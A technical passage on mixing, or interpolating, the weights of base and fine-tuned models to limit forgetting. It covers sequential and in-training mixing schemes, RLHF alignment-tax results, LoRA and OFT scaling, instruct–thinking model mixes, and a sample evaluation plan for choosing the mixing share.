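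Anyone with some data for both tasks can test the weighting on their own model. A few hundred examples of each task may be enough to estimate the Fisher diagonals. They can then divide each diagonal by its average and measure performance on both tasks at the same values of α, with and without the weighting. If the results are nearly the same, the tasks probably depend on much the same weights, or the diagonal fails to capture the difference. In either case, the plain average is the better choice because it is simpler.

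## Mixing again after every task or during training

A model that has learned one new task often has to learn another. Its developer can mix the weights again after each task, or several times during one fine-tuning run. How well the model still performs each task then depends on which weights each period of training starts from and which networks are averaged.

### What repetition does to the weights

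Let δk be the change that training on task k makes to the weights. If each round starts from the last mix, M, training ends at M + δk, and mixing the two gives

(1−α)·M + α·(M + δk) = M + αδk

After K tasks the weights are therefore

θ0 + α(δ1 + δ2 + … + δK)

Every change shrinks by the same factor, whenever it came. Sequential patching works this way if α stays the same in every round.

In mean-IMM, each round starts from the last unmixed network, and the average comes at the end. The kth network is θ0 + δ1 + … + δk, so all K networks contain the first change but only one contains the last. Their equal average is

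θ0 + δ1 + [(K−1)/K]·δ2 + … + (1/K)·δK

The table gives the share of each change that survives three tasks under these two schemes and two others.

| Each round starts from | Networks averaged | δ1 | δ2 | δ3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last mix | Last mix and new network, α = 1/2, every round | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Last unmixed network | All three trained networks, at the end | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Base model | All three trained networks, at the end | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
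| Last mix | Base model and new network, α = 1/2, every round | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The first scheme treats the new tasks equally, while the second favours the earliest one. The second also keeps all the forgetting that δ1 caused, because the base model isn't in the average. Adding the base model as a fourth network lowers the shares of the three changes to 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Giving the last network a larger share reduces the bias towards early tasks. With plain averaging on the shuffled-digit tasks, Lee and colleagues got their best result when the last network's share was 0.55, which keeps 78% of the second change and 55% of the third. Restarting from the base model shrinks every task's share as more tasks arrive, and mixing back with the base model each time favours the newest task.

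Keeping the same share of every task's change doesn't guarantee equal influence, because each change depends on the weights training started from. Suppose a weight is 0 in the base model and every new task works best with it at 1. If α = 0.5 and each round starts from the last mix, the weight goes to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875. Training on all three tasks one after another and mixing only at the end also keeps half of every change, but the weight ends at 0.5 because only the first task changes it. When every task moves a weight in the same direction, the base model's share after K rounds of mixing is (1−α)^K. With α = 0.5, that is 12.5% after three rounds and 0.1% after ten.

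In the quadratic model, forgetting of the original skills builds up over repeated rounds of fine-tuning and mixing. Suppose each round's weight change, applied in full, would by itself cause an amount of forgetting A. One round mixed at α = 0.5 then causes A/4. Four such rounds cause A in total if the changes affect the old task independently, and 4A if they are identical.

Even so, a network can stay linearly connected to its base model through several rounds of training. In *Recyclable Tuning for Continual Pre-training*, Qin, Qian and colleagues (2023) trained the language model RoBERTa further on biomedical papers, product reviews, computer-science papers and news, in that order. They fine-tuned the original and each later version on the same chemistry task, and performance dipped only slightly midway between the fine-tuned original and each fine-tuned later version. The dip was larger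 after the reviews than after the news, so the kind of text mattered more than the amount of training. But both models in each comparison had learned the chemistry task, so the result is weak evidence about whether mixing preserves the original model's other skills.

### Mixing after each task: CoMA and CoFiMA

In *Weighted Ensemble Models Are Strong Continual Learners*, Marouf, Roy and colleagues (2023) start each round of training from the last mix. Their plain version, Continual Model Averaging (CoMA), leaves the first trained network unmixed and gives each later one a constant share α of the new mix. With their usual α of 0.4, the newly trained network's shares for three tasks are 1, 0.4 and 0.4.

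Continual Fisher-weighted Model Averaging (CoFiMA) applies the mode-IMM formula to the previous mix and the new network. It stores Fisher values for only the most recent task, so from the third task on, it gives no special protection to weights that matter only to the first task.

The experiments used four image datasets, each split into ten tasks with different classes. The network, a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, had to choose among all the classes seen so far without knowing which task a picture came from. The average excludes the output rows for new classes. The table gives accuracy in percent after the last task.

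| Method | Birds | Cars | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning in sequence | 68.1 | 49.7 | 88.9 | 71.8 |
| SLCA, no averaging | 84.7 | 67.7 | 91.5 | 77.0 |
| Restart from base, average all | 82.5 | 36.2 | 61.7 | 44.9 |
| CoMA | 86.0 | 73.4 | 92.0 | 77.5 |
| CoFiMA | 87.1 | 77.0 | 92.8 | 78.3 |
| Joint training | 88.0 | 80.3 | 93.2 | 79.6 |

SLCA trains the body at a low learning rate, then retrains the output layer on artificial features generated from a stored mean and covariance for each class. CoMA and CoFiMA do both too, so SLCA is the fairest baseline for them. Averaging adds 0.5 to 5.6 points to SLCA, and Fisher weighting adds another 0.8 to 3.6.

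Restarting from the base model did badly on three of the four datasets. Marouf and colleagues attribute this to the distance between the separate solutions. A simpler reason may be that, with ten tasks, the average keeps only a tenth of each change and so stays close to the pretrained network. A simple classifier on that network's unchanged features scored 80.7% on birds and 28.6% on cars, not far below the averaged networks.

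On CIFAR-100, mixing each new network with the original base model did worse than CoFiMA. By the algebra above, ten rounds at α = 0.5 keep only about a thousandth of the first round's change to the weights. CoFiMA also uses Fisher weighting, so the choice of model to mix with may not explain the whole difference.

The "old tasks" in these experiments are the earlier tasks in the sequence. Marouf and colleagues didn't test how well the mixes kept the pretrained network's skills. Mirzadeh and colleagues found the joint solution off the line between the single-task models, but Marouf and colleagues cite them as evidence that a model good at two tasks often lies on that line.

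The starting point also mattered when Udandarao, Roth and colleagues (2024) trained CLIP on 20 tasks in turn, drawn from 41 datasets, in *How to Merge Your Multimodal Models Over Time?*. They varied the model each round started from, the model they would release after it, and which of nine merging techniques they used. The first two choices mattered most, and elaborate merging techniques did little better than a weighted average. Restarting each round from the base model and merging all the resulting models did worse than ordinary sequential training that replayed old data.

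### Mixing at fixed intervals during training

Kleiman, Dziugaite and colleagues (2025), in *Soup to Go*, mix while the network is still learning the new task. Their method, Sequential Fine-tuning with Averaging (SFA), has four steps:

1. Save the starting weights as a fixed reference.
2. Train on the new task for a fraction p of the run.
3. Replace the current weights with a mix of the reference and the current weights, by default at α = 0.5.
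4. Continue training from the mix, and repeat until the end of the run, which also ends with a mix.

With p = 1, this method mixes the weights once, at the end. At the other extreme, mixing after every step acts much like the equal-importance penalty that Lubana and colleagues tested.

If each of n stretches of training adds the same change d, the final weights are

θ0 + (α + α² + … + αⁿ)·d

where θ0 is the reference. With four stretches and α = 0.5, the network ends 0.94d from the reference. A single mix after the same training ends 2d away.

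This formula predicts distances close to those that Kleiman and colleagues measured. They trained Pythia, a language model with 2.8 billion weights, on mathematics and then on law. The predictions below divide the unmixed run's distance into equal steps. The mathematics score is accuracy on GSM8K, a set of word problems. The model scored 38% on it before the law training. The law score is accuracy on CaseHOLD, a test about court cases.

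| Mixing | Distance, measured | Distance, predicted | Mathematics (%) | Law (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0 | – | 0 | 76 |
| Once, at the end | 45.5 | 45.5 | 5 | 74 |
| Every half of the run | 35.4 | 34.1 | 13 | 69 |
| Every quarter | 24.2 | 21.3 | 31 | 67 |
| Every tenth | 10.9 | 9.1 | 36 | 59 |

More frequent mixing keeps the network closer to the reference, but so does using a smaller α for a single mix at the end. A single mix at α = 0.25 gives a network about 22.7 from the reference, slightly closer than the one mixed every quarter. However, it scored only 27% on mathematics and 42% on law, while the network mixed every quarter scored 31% and 67%. Training after each mix apparently lets the network relearn the new task without moving far from the old weights.

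The advantage was large for two other models that learned mathematics and then law. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, mixing every quarter kept 35% on mathematics, against 1% for a single halfway mix, and the law scores differed by at most two points. With Llama 2 (7 billion weights), mixing every quarter kept 46%, against 0.15% for a halfway mix and 9.6% for a single mix at α = 0.25. But some of this retention came from not learning the new task. On terms of service, a third part of the law task, Llama 2 stayed at the untrained model's 13%, while fine-tuning without mixing reached 86%.

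The advantage disappeared when Pythia learned mathematics and then programming. A single halfway mix and mixing after each half of the run both scored 33% on mathematics and 6% on programming.

#### Controlled comparisons

Most of these results come from single runs. A later version of the paper compared the methods over several random seeds, using Qwen3-1.7B trained on mathematics and then law. SFA mixed the weights gently four times, with α at about 0.84 each time.

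| Method | Mathematics (%) | Law (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before law training | 74.8 | 35.2 |
| Fine-tuning, original learning rate | 67.1 | 91.3 |
| Fine-tuning, half the learning rate | 70.9 | 90.2 |
| Single mix at α = 0.5 | 72.3 | 88.5 |
| SFA | 72.3 | 90.4 |

SFA scored two points higher than a single mix on law and the same on mathematics. This may be because SFA keeps more of the new training. By the formula, four mixes at 0.84 leave the network about 2.64d from the reference, which is farther than a single halfway mix leaves it.

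Halving the learning rate achieved most of the improvement without any mixing. Over five seeds, SFA scored an average of 0.65 points higher than training at the lower rate on mathematics and 0.11 points higher on law. Both differences were smaller than the variation between runs.

One experiment fine-tuned the pretrained Qwen3-1.7B directly on law, which is the closest match to mixing a base model with its fine-tuned copy. Ordinary fine-tuning cut the mathematics score from 79.9% to 28.2%. A single halfway mix preserved more of the mathematics score than SFA did, but scored lower on law (87.5% against 89.9%).

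The best time to mix also depends on how quickly the network learns. On 20 successive image tasks, the best settings were p = 0.98 for Food-101 and p = 0.96 for CIFAR-100, so the first mix came just before the end of each task. The network needed much of the run to learn these tasks, and an earlier mix could undo learning that had barely begun.

### Mixing when the network has moved too far

*ORBIT* (Verma, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) mixes only when the network gets too far from the original, rather than at fixed intervals, which don't depend on how fast the weights are changing.

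Gemma3-1B, a chat model, was fine-tuned to recommend products. The input lists the items a customer has reviewed, each written as four new tokens, and the output is the next item. Ordinary fine-tuning destroyed nearly all the model's performance on eight text benchmarks within 2,000 steps. Mixing the finished network with the original gave no good compromise between recommendation and text performance at any α tried.

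After every training step, ORBIT measures the share of weights whose sign differs from the original. If this exceeds a threshold (0.7% or 0.75% in the main experiments), it replaces the network with the halfway mix and checks again. After k halvings in a row, the weights are

θ0 + (θ − θ0)/2^k

If fine-tuning has flipped a weight's sign and made it r times its original size, the weight returns to its original sign after k halvings, once 2^k > 1 + r. For example, a weight that went from 0.1 to −0.5 needs three halvings, which bring it to −0.2, −0.05 and 0.025. Repeated halving therefore always meets the threshold eventually, though in the experiments one halving was always enough. The weights for the new tokens have no trained original, so ORBIT doesn't mix or count them.

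Each cell below gives the average text score, then the percentage of cases in which the top ten recommendations included the right item.

| Method | Sports goods, 1B model | Toys, 1B model | Sports goods, 4B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 35.7 / 0 | 35.7 / 0 | 57.0 / 0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.5 / 3.76 | 15.6 / 6.57 | 15.6 / 3.63 |
| SFA, every 2,000 steps | 30.3 / 2.15 | 28.6 / 4.36 | 48.1 / 2.54 |
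| ORBIT | 29.0 / 2.58 | 30.9 / 4.55 | 47.9 / 2.58 |

ORBIT kept most of the text skills but lost about 30% of the recommendation score. It scored higher than SFA on both measures for toys, while for sports goods its recommendations were better but its text performance was worse. With the 4B model, ORBIT and SFA were almost equal. In a 1B run, the number of steps between ORBIT's mixes grew during training and settled at about 3,000, so mixing at a well-chosen fixed interval may work nearly as well.

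The failure of a single mix is harder to interpret. The learning rate in ordinary fine-tuning peaked at 0.02, while ORBIT used a constant 0.001 for up to four times as many steps. High learning rates can create loss barriers between the original and fine-tuned weights, so a single mix might have done better after training at the lower rate.

### Choosing a schedule

| | Once, at the end | After each task | During training |
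|---|---|---|---|
| Extra weights to store | The base model | The last mix | A reference copy, in use throughout the run |
| Cost of trying another setting | Testing a new mix | Testing a new mix, but a change to an earlier round means retraining later ones | A new training run |
| Main risk | No point on the line does both tasks | Small losses add up over many rounds | Early mixes hold back the new task |

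None of the three methods needs old data for plain averaging, but choosing α, the interval or the threshold still requires testing the old skills. CoFiMA must also compute its Fisher values while each task's data is available. A small sample of old data can take less storage than a second model. For Qwen3-1.7B, the reference copy took 6.9 gigabytes, while 500 mathematics problems took less than half a megabyte. Replaying those problems as 1% of the input kept the mathematics score about two points higher than SFA did, but lowered the law score by 0.7 points.

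The order of tasks can matter a great deal. Kleiman and colleagues trained Pythia on mathematics first, then on law and programming in either order, mixing the weights after every quarter of the run. The model scored 5.5% on programming when programming came last and 0.1% when law came last. In another experiment, on four text-classification tasks with Qwen3-14B, SFA averaged 79.9% in both orders tested.

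The choice of reference also determines which skills the mixing protects. On the same four tasks, keeping the checkpoint from just after the second task as the reference for the rest of the sequence, instead of updating it each time, raised accuracy on the second task by 3.3 points and lowered it on the third by 1.8. Lookahead, an older method that updates its reference at every mix, reached 80.7% on these tasks with a tuned setting, so a fixed reference isn't essential.

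For one new task, it makes sense to start by mixing once, after fine-tuning, because testing many values of α takes little compute. If no value works, a lower learning rate is the next thing to try. Mixing during training is most promising when performance on the old tasks drops sharply early in the run.

For a series of tasks, a reasonable default is to mix the weights after each task and start training on the next task from the mixed weights. Each mix should be tested on the same tests as the original base model, with a limit on the total drop in score from that model. A limit of one point per round, measured against the previous mix, would allow a drop of ten points after ten rounds.

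## Mixing base and fine-tuned language models

An image classifier's old task is usually to assign labels from a fixed list, but a language model's old task includes everything people use it for, such as translating, recalling facts, writing code and following instructions. Accuracy on ImageNet can be a poor guide even to accuracy on another set of labelled pictures, so no single test can represent a language model's performance across all these uses.

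Language models also produce much longer outputs than classifiers, which pick a single label. They write one token at a time and take their own earlier tokens as input. Suppose a single wrong token spoils an answer of 1,000 tokens. If the model gets 0.01% of tokens wrong, about 90% of its answers are right, but at 0.1% only 37% are. Real models correct some of their own mistakes, so the drop isn't always this steep. Still, a mix whose loss is almost as low as the original's can do noticeably worse on long answers.

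### Training on human preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to write answers that people prefer, using a reward that predicts their preferences. The model often loses other abilities in the process, a loss researchers call the alignment tax. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports an early systematic test of mixing as a remedy.

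The researchers first trained OpenLLaMA-3B, a model with about 3 billion weights, to follow instructions, and used the result as the base model. They then fine-tuned it to give helpful and harmless answers. In each of ten rounds, the model generated 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model scored the answers, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the best answer to each prompt.

As the reward rose, reading comprehension and French-to-English translation kept getting worse. Scores on common-sense questions rose at first and then fell, so someone who tested the model only on those questions early in training would have seen no decline.

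Lin and colleagues then mixed the networks from before and after RLHF and plotted reward against each ability. Giving the base model more weight restored abilities but lowered the reward. At a given reward, mixing generally kept more ability than stopping early, penalising changes to the weights or outputs, or training with LoRA. With PPO, another RLHF algorithm, mixing also gave a better trade-off than the usual penalty for moving away from the base model's output probabilities.

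Of the alternatives to mixing, replaying pretraining text during RLHF came closest to matching it. Replay did better on reading comprehension but not on common sense or translation, even when the replayed text was four times the size of the preference data. The researchers suggest that the replayed text misses some abilities because it is a tiny sample of the model's 1.2 trillion pretraining tokens.

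They recommend α = 0.2 to reduce the tax without lowering the reward. In their formulas, α is the weight given to the RLHF model, so this mix would be 80% base model. It would be surprising if a network so close to the base model kept the full reward, so the recommendation may instead use α for the base model's share. Repeating the sweep over α would be safer than copying the number.

#### Different shares for different layers

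The researchers also divided the network's 26 layers into three parts and mixed one part at a time, leaving the other two as they were after RLHF. Mixing only the first eight layers improved both the reward and the old abilities.

The researchers base their explanation on a simplified classifier that uses n weak features of the input, each of which fails with probability p. Its accuracy grows with (1−p)·√n. If two classifiers for similar tasks use entirely different features, their average does as well as one classifier with 2n features, because the features seldom all fail together. If they use the same features, averaging doesn't improve accuracy. If the tasks are unrelated, one classifier's features don't help the other. The researchers argue that early layers do work that all language tasks share, such as representing words, so mixing should help most there. The experimental results are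 consistent with this, but the proof covers a one-layer classifier, and the researchers extend it to the layers of a language model by analogy.

Based on this finding, they developed heterogeneous model averaging, which gives each of the three parts its own coefficient and keeps the mean of the three at a chosen α. The method picks the coefficients that make the mixed network most likely to produce a set of about 2,000 high-reward answers from the RLHF model, so it needs no data for the old abilities. It did better than plain mixing with all three RLHF algorithms they tried. Using six or nine parts instead of three raised the reward but lowered reading comprehension. When they fitted a coefficient for every layer to reading-comprehension data, performance on common-sense tasks hardly improved.

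The researchers also applied the method to two released chat models with about 7 billion weights. They measured how often GPT-4 preferred the models' answers to its own.

| Model | Win rate (%) | Reading (F1) | Common sense (%) | Translation (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.10 | 37.47 | 66.34 | 36.55 |
| The same, mixed by layer | 9.32 | 38.93 | 66.55 | 37.23 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3 | 41.15 | 66.3 | 38.09 |
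| The same, mixed by layer | 11.5 | 42.45 | 66.4 | 38.71 |

All eight scores rose, but only slightly. The comparison leaves out plain mixing, so it is unclear how much the separate coefficients contributed.

### Mixing with adapters

People often fine-tune language models with adapters such as LoRA, which leave the original weights frozen. For each weight matrix W0, LoRA trains two thin matrices, B and A, and adds their product, multiplied by a fixed scale s:

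W1 = W0 + s·B·A

Putting this into the mixing formula gives

(1−α)·W0 + α·W1 = W0 + α·s·B·A

Scaling a LoRA update by α gives exactly the same result as mixing the full weights of the base and fine-tuned models. A user can try a new α by changing one number, without storing a second full model. The product BA must be multiplied by α only once, because multiplying both B and A by α would scale the update by α², turning an intended half into a quarter.

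Orthogonal fine-tuning (OFT) works differently. It multiplies W0 by a matrix R that rotates the layer's inputs without changing their lengths. The straight line between "no rotation" and R leaves the set of rotations. For instance, the average of a vector and the same vector turned by 90 degrees is 29% shorter than either. OFT builds R from a matrix Q whose entries determine how far each direction turns:

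R = (I + Q)·(I − Q)⁻¹

Huang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *PEFT-Arena*, therefore scale Q by √α and recompute R, so every point on the resulting curve is a true rotation. They use the square root because a small rotation moves the weights by a distance proportional to its angle, and they want α to measure the square of that distance. At α = 0.25, the network has turned about half as far as the fully fine-tuned one.

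#### Did fine-tuning go too far?

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned two language models on mathematics or medicine. Their general score averages three tests, which cover following instructions, recalling facts and reasoning. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B after training on mathematics.

| Training | Mathematics (%) | General (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 35.3 | 47.0 |
| All weights, on worked solutions | 50.6 | 34.2 |
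| LoRA, on worked solutions | 42.5 | 39.2 |
| OFT, on worked solutions | 46.9 | 44.4 |
| All weights, by reinforcement learning | 47.6 | 48.7 |

The average understates the worst damage, because the score for recalling facts fell from 26.4% to 2.1% when fine-tuning changed all the weights. But the general tests used a context of only 1,024 tokens. A model that has learned to write long solutions may reach that limit before it answers, so some of the measured loss could be a change of style. Reinforcement learning did not lower the general score here, so mixing had no loss to repair.

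The researchers mixed the weights to test whether fine-tuning on worked solutions had moved them further than necessary, and found that it often had. Moving the weights part of the way back recovered general ability and kept much of the gain on the new task. Checkpoints saved during training followed a differently shaped curve, so the researchers concluded that stopping early can't reach the best trade-off. Ilharco and colleagues had found mixing and early stopping about equally good for CLIP, so whether mixing is better may depend on the model or the length of training.

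The OFT model on its curved path gives the clearest figures.

| α (curved path) | Mathematics (%) | General (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.3 | 47.0 |
| 0.1 | 43.1 | 48.2 |
| 0.3 | 45.8 | 48.6 |
| 0.5 | 46.6 | 46.9 |
| 0.7 | 47.4 | 45.3 |
| 0.9 | 45.0 | 44.3 |
| 1 | 46.9 | 44.4 |

At α = 0.3, the model keeps 90% of the gain in mathematics and scores higher than the base model on the general tests. If both losses were quadratic, it would keep about 80% of the gain and have 30% of the forgetting, because the squared distance from the base model is proportional to α here. The measured results are better than that, although the dip in the mathematics score at α = 0.9 suggests a margin of error of a point or two.

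The same OFT model did worse on the straight path, with 43.9% on both measures at α = 0.3. This comparison is hard to trust because scores on the straight path barely change between α = 0.1 and 0.9, with mathematics always close to 44%. A network that is 90% base model should score much nearer to the base model's 35.3%, so there may have been a fault in how these mixes were built. Such a fault would make the size of the curve's advantage uncertain, but it wouldn't affect the geometric argument for the curve.

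Later layers had changed much more than early ones, so the researchers also tried shrinking every layer's update to the size of the smallest. This method needs no search for α, and it raised the LoRA model's mathematics score from 42.5% to 44.9% and its general score from 39.2% to 43.1%. For the OFT model trained on mathematics, however, a single coefficient of 0.4 did slightly better on both measures than either layer-wise rule.

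Mixing also helped after long reinforcement learning. After 500 steps with LoRA, the model solved 73.8% of mathematics problems at least once in 64 attempts. Mixing at α = 0.3 raised this to 75.3% and the general score from 43.3% to 48.1%. The researchers report the best of several mixes, so a user should expect a somewhat smaller gain. Mixing doesn't work for every fine-tuned model, and the ORBIT researchers found no good mix for the chat model they had taught to recommend products.

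### Fast answers and long reasoning

Some developers release two versions of a language model: an instruct model, which answers directly, and a thinking model, which first writes out a long chain of reasoning and so takes more time and computing power. A mix of the two might reason well while using less of both. *Revisiting Model Interpolation for Efficient Reasoning* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the developers of Kimi k1.5 had already averaged the weights of a long-reasoning model and a short-reasoning one in equal shares.

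The two models in these pairs are usually both fine-tuned from the same base model, rather than one being fine-tuned from the other. In the Qwen3-4B family, Wu and colleagues found the two versions closer to each other than either was to the pretrained model. In the table, α is the thinking model's share of the mix. AIME is a mathematics competition, and IFEval tests whether answers follow instructions such as length limits. The last column shows the share of IFEval answers that contain the marker the thinking model uses to end its reasoning.

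| α | AIME 2025 (%) | IFEval (%) | Tokens per IFEval answer | End marker (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.6 | 83.5 | 1,174 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 52.2 | 79.7 | 4,933 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 55.8 | 70.2 | 6,492 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 62.5 | 68.8 | 2,932 | 70 |
| 0.6 | 71.0 | 85.9 | 1,445 | 100 |
| 0.8 | 80.5 | 86.9 | 1,556 | 100 |
| 1 | 80.4 | 86.6 | 2,091 | 100 |

Mathematics scores rise up to α = 0.8, where the mix matches the thinking model while using 23% fewer tokens on AIME. Instruction following drops sharply at intermediate values of α. At α = 0.5, the default for image models, the mix scores about 16 points below the average of the two original models.

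An example answer at α = 0.4 suggests a cause. The mixed model reasoned at length, as the thinking model would, but then ended its reasoning with a marker meant for tool calls. Software that removes the reasoning looks for the correct marker, so it would treat the whole text as the answer, which would break almost any limit on length or format. The last column therefore shows only how often the model closes its reasoning properly. The reasoning itself appears earlier on the path and more gradually.

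A sudden change like this doesn't require a barrier in the loss, because the network's behaviour can switch quickly even when its scores change smoothly. Suppose the score of the correct marker minus the score of its rival rises evenly from −10 at α = 0 to +10 at α = 1. With the sampling settings used for these mixes, which divide score differences by 0.6, the probability of the correct marker rises from 3% at α = 0.4 to 50% at 0.5 and 97% at 0.6.

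The position of the switch varies. In a 30-billion-weight pair from the same family, it came between 0.5 and 0.8, and the dip in IFEval was only about five points. *The Thinking Spectrum* (Lan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested the same two pairs in steps of 0.01 between 0.6 and 0.7. With the larger pair, most of the improvement on AIME 2024 came between 0.60 and 0.63, while scores on a harder competition began to rise only at about 0.69. A sweep in steps of 0.1 can easily miss such differences.

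#### Why the path works at all

Lan and colleagues expected mixing to cause problems because these models are unusually far apart. The distance between the two 4-billion-weight versions is 7.9% of the length of the instruct model's weight vector, compared with about 0.6% for two pairs that others had merged successfully. None of the mixes collapsed, but deleting a random half of the differences and enlarging the rest to compensate destroyed nearly all language ability, so some changes of this kind do break the network.

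They suggest that mixing approximates the checkpoints that training the instruct model into the thinking model would produce, but acknowledge having no mathematical proof. Huang and colleagues found different curves for checkpoints and mixes, which is evidence against the idea, at least for training on worked solutions.

The two groups also disagree about more elaborate merging methods. Wu and colleagues found plain mixing clearly better, but they tried several values of α for it and took the other methods' settings from earlier work. Lan and colleagues made a fairer comparison by varying the strength of every method, and they found much the same trade-offs for each.

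One of Wu and colleagues' experiments comes closer to mixing with a base model. They mixed the 4-billion-weight thinking model with the pretrained model at α = 0.8. Accuracy fell from the thinking model's 80.4% to 67.7% on AIME, from 86.6% to 85.0% on IFEval, and from 65.8% to 62.3% on a set of graduate-level science questions. None of these tests covers anything the pretrained model does better, so the results show the mix's losses in accuracy but not its possible benefit.

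#### A different mix for each question

Yang and colleagues choose α separately for each question, so that easy questions get quick answers. Their results for Qwen3-4B show the same switch, although they describe the path between the models as smooth. The share of answers with explicit reasoning is 0% at α = 0.3, 64% at 0.5 and 100% at 0.7.

One of their two methods needs no training. It asks both models for a short answer and measures their confidence, C_I for the instruct model and C_T for the thinking model, from the probabilities of the answer's tokens. It then computes

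S = 1 − (C_I + C_T)/2 + |C_I − C_T|

and converts S to an α between 0 and 1 with an S-shaped function. If both models have a confidence of 0.9, S is 0.1 and the mix stays near the instruct model. If the confidences are 0.9 and 0.3, S is 1.0 and the mix moves towards the thinking model. The other method trains a small network to predict which α is most accurate for a question, with shorter answers breaking ties.

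| Model | Average accuracy (%) | Tokens, relative to the thinking model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking model | 88.2 | 100 |
| Fixed mix, α = 0.7 | 89.9 | 73 |
| α from confidence | 90.7 | 60 |
| α from a trained network | 91.6 | 71 |

The trained network's lead of 1.7 points over the fixed mix comes entirely from two AIME tests with 30 problems each. On the other three tests, the network matched the fixed mix or did slightly worse. The confidence method's token savings are more convincing, but it needs extra computation, including running both models and building new weights for each question.

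A second pair shows that mixing can be much less useful. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is a reasoning model fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On the fairly easy word problems of GSM8K, the halfway mix scored 91.9%, better than either original, and used a third as many tokens as the reasoning model. On the harder problems of AIME 2024, it scored 20%, the same as the base model, while the reasoning model scored 43.3%, and it still used 86% as many tokens as the reasoning model. A developer who tested the mix only on GSM8K would have missed its much lower accuracy on hard problems.

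Other researchers have built on these mixes. *OckBench* (2025) uses a Qwen3-4B mix with α = 0.6, which a sweep had placed just after the switch to stable reasoning. *ThinkSwitch* (2026) describes fine-tuning the instruct model with a low-rank adapter, then mixing it with the thinking model to pass on what it learned. The method assumes that the two models are closely related and that useful behaviour survives locally, though not necessarily everywhere, on the path between them. *Leveraging Instruction Tuning and Merging for Reasoning Model Adaptation* (Feng, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) also combines these two techniques.

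### Reports from released models

SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion weights, is the best-documented case of a developer mixing in older weights to recover a lost skill. According to Hugging Face's *SmolLM3*, the developers trained the model on texts of up to 64,000 tokens and used another technique to let it handle 128,000. They then trained it for reasoning, and then on preferences.

They then averaged several preference-trained checkpoints and mixed the result with a checkpoint from the middle of training that was good at long texts. They found that 0.9 of the averaged model and 0.1 of the earlier checkpoint worked best. They reported that this mix restored the base model's score on RULER, a test of long inputs, for texts of up to 128,000 tokens.

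A full recovery from a 10% share is more than the quadratic model predicts, since at α = 0.9 a mix should still have 81% of the forgetting. RULER scores whole answers, so a small change in the weights could switch many of them from wrong to right, as a small change did with the end-of-reasoning marker. The older model in the mix may also have been more than a plain earlier checkpoint, since Hugging Face's *SmolLM3 3B checkpoints* lists a long-context "expert" among the products of the later training stages.

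In a similar project, described in *Extending AFM-4.5B to 64k Context Length*, Arcee AI extended its model's maximum input from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens through merging, distillation and much trial and error. The company reports good results on both short and long texts. In Crisostomi's two examples from 2026, the models for animal sounds and robotics, a skill also returned after mixing.

Such reports show that a mixed model was good enough to release, but they are weaker evidence that mixing was the reason. Arcee AI changed several things at once, and developers have little reason to publish mixes that failed. A proper control would compare the mix with the same model unmixed, with a mix that uses an older checkpoint lacking the lost skill, and with the unmixed model after a short extra round of training on that skill. The second comparison matters because averaging sometimes improves a network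 regardless of the other network's skills.

Outsiders could run much of this test on SmolLM3, because Hugging Face has published the checkpoints from each stage. Mixes with 0%, 5%, 10% and 20% of the long-context checkpoint would show how suddenly the skill returns, and tests of reasoning and instruction following would show how much those abilities decline.

### A plan for one model

Suppose a company has used LoRA to fine-tune a chat model on its customer-support conversations. To choose α, it needs several tests of old abilities, each with its own limit. The limits below are examples.

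| Ability | What to test | Largest acceptable loss |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | IFEval | 2 points |
| Recalling facts | Short factual questions | 2 points |
| Long reasoning | Hard mathematics problems, with room for full solutions | 2 points |
| Long inputs | RULER, at the longest length users need | 2 points |
| A second language | Support questions in that language | 3 points |
| Refusing harmful requests | Harmful requests and harmless ones that look similar | 1 point |
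| Brevity | Average tokens per answer in all the other tests | 20% more tokens |

The company can first test α = 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 1 by changing the adapter's scale. The list includes 0.9 because a small share of old weights was apparently enough for SmolLM3. The company should then test steps of 0.05 around the most promising value. For a mix of an instruct and a thinking model, these steps should cover at least 0.4 to 0.8.

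Running seven tests on each of five mixes gives 35 comparisons. If each has a 5% chance of showing a loss that isn't real, one or two probably will, so any surprising result needs a second test on fresh examples. Someone should also read a few dozen complete answers from the chosen mix, because a benchmark may miss misplaced markers or reasoning that has leaked into the reply.

The company should reject a mix if:

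- any ability falls below its limit, even if the average has risen;
- a mix 0.05 away behaves very differently, since the chosen one is then close to a switch;
- its answers contain formatting faults or have become much longer;
- an unmixed model trained at a lower learning rate does as well on both the old and new tasks.

At α = 0.8, the model might handle support questions almost as well as the fine-tuned one but lose nine points on long inputs and nothing elsewhere. The average loss over the six abilities measured in points would be only 1.5 points, which would hide the drop on long inputs. If every ability is within its limit at α = 0.6, but support answers are three points worse than the fine-tuned model's, the company should test 0.65, 0.7 and 0.75 before settling for 0.6. If the loss on long inputs exceeds its limit at all three, 0.6 is the best mix available, and the company has to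 decide whether preserving performance on long inputs is worth losing three points on support questions.

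## When another method keeps the old task better

If every mix breaks one of the limits, a developer can fine-tune again with a method that protects old skills, or keep both models and combine their outputs for each question. Both options take more computation than averaging the weights, so the choice depends on how much more of the old skills they preserve.

### Mixing against CFA

In a recent test of mixing, Kumar and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-VL-2B, a model with about 2 billion weights, on a navigation task. The model looks at a grid and writes a list of moves, such as up, right and down. Training raised its accuracy from 3.5% to 78.7%. The researchers then mixed the trained model with the base model at nine values of α and compared the mixes with their own training method, Content-Free Anchoring (CFA).

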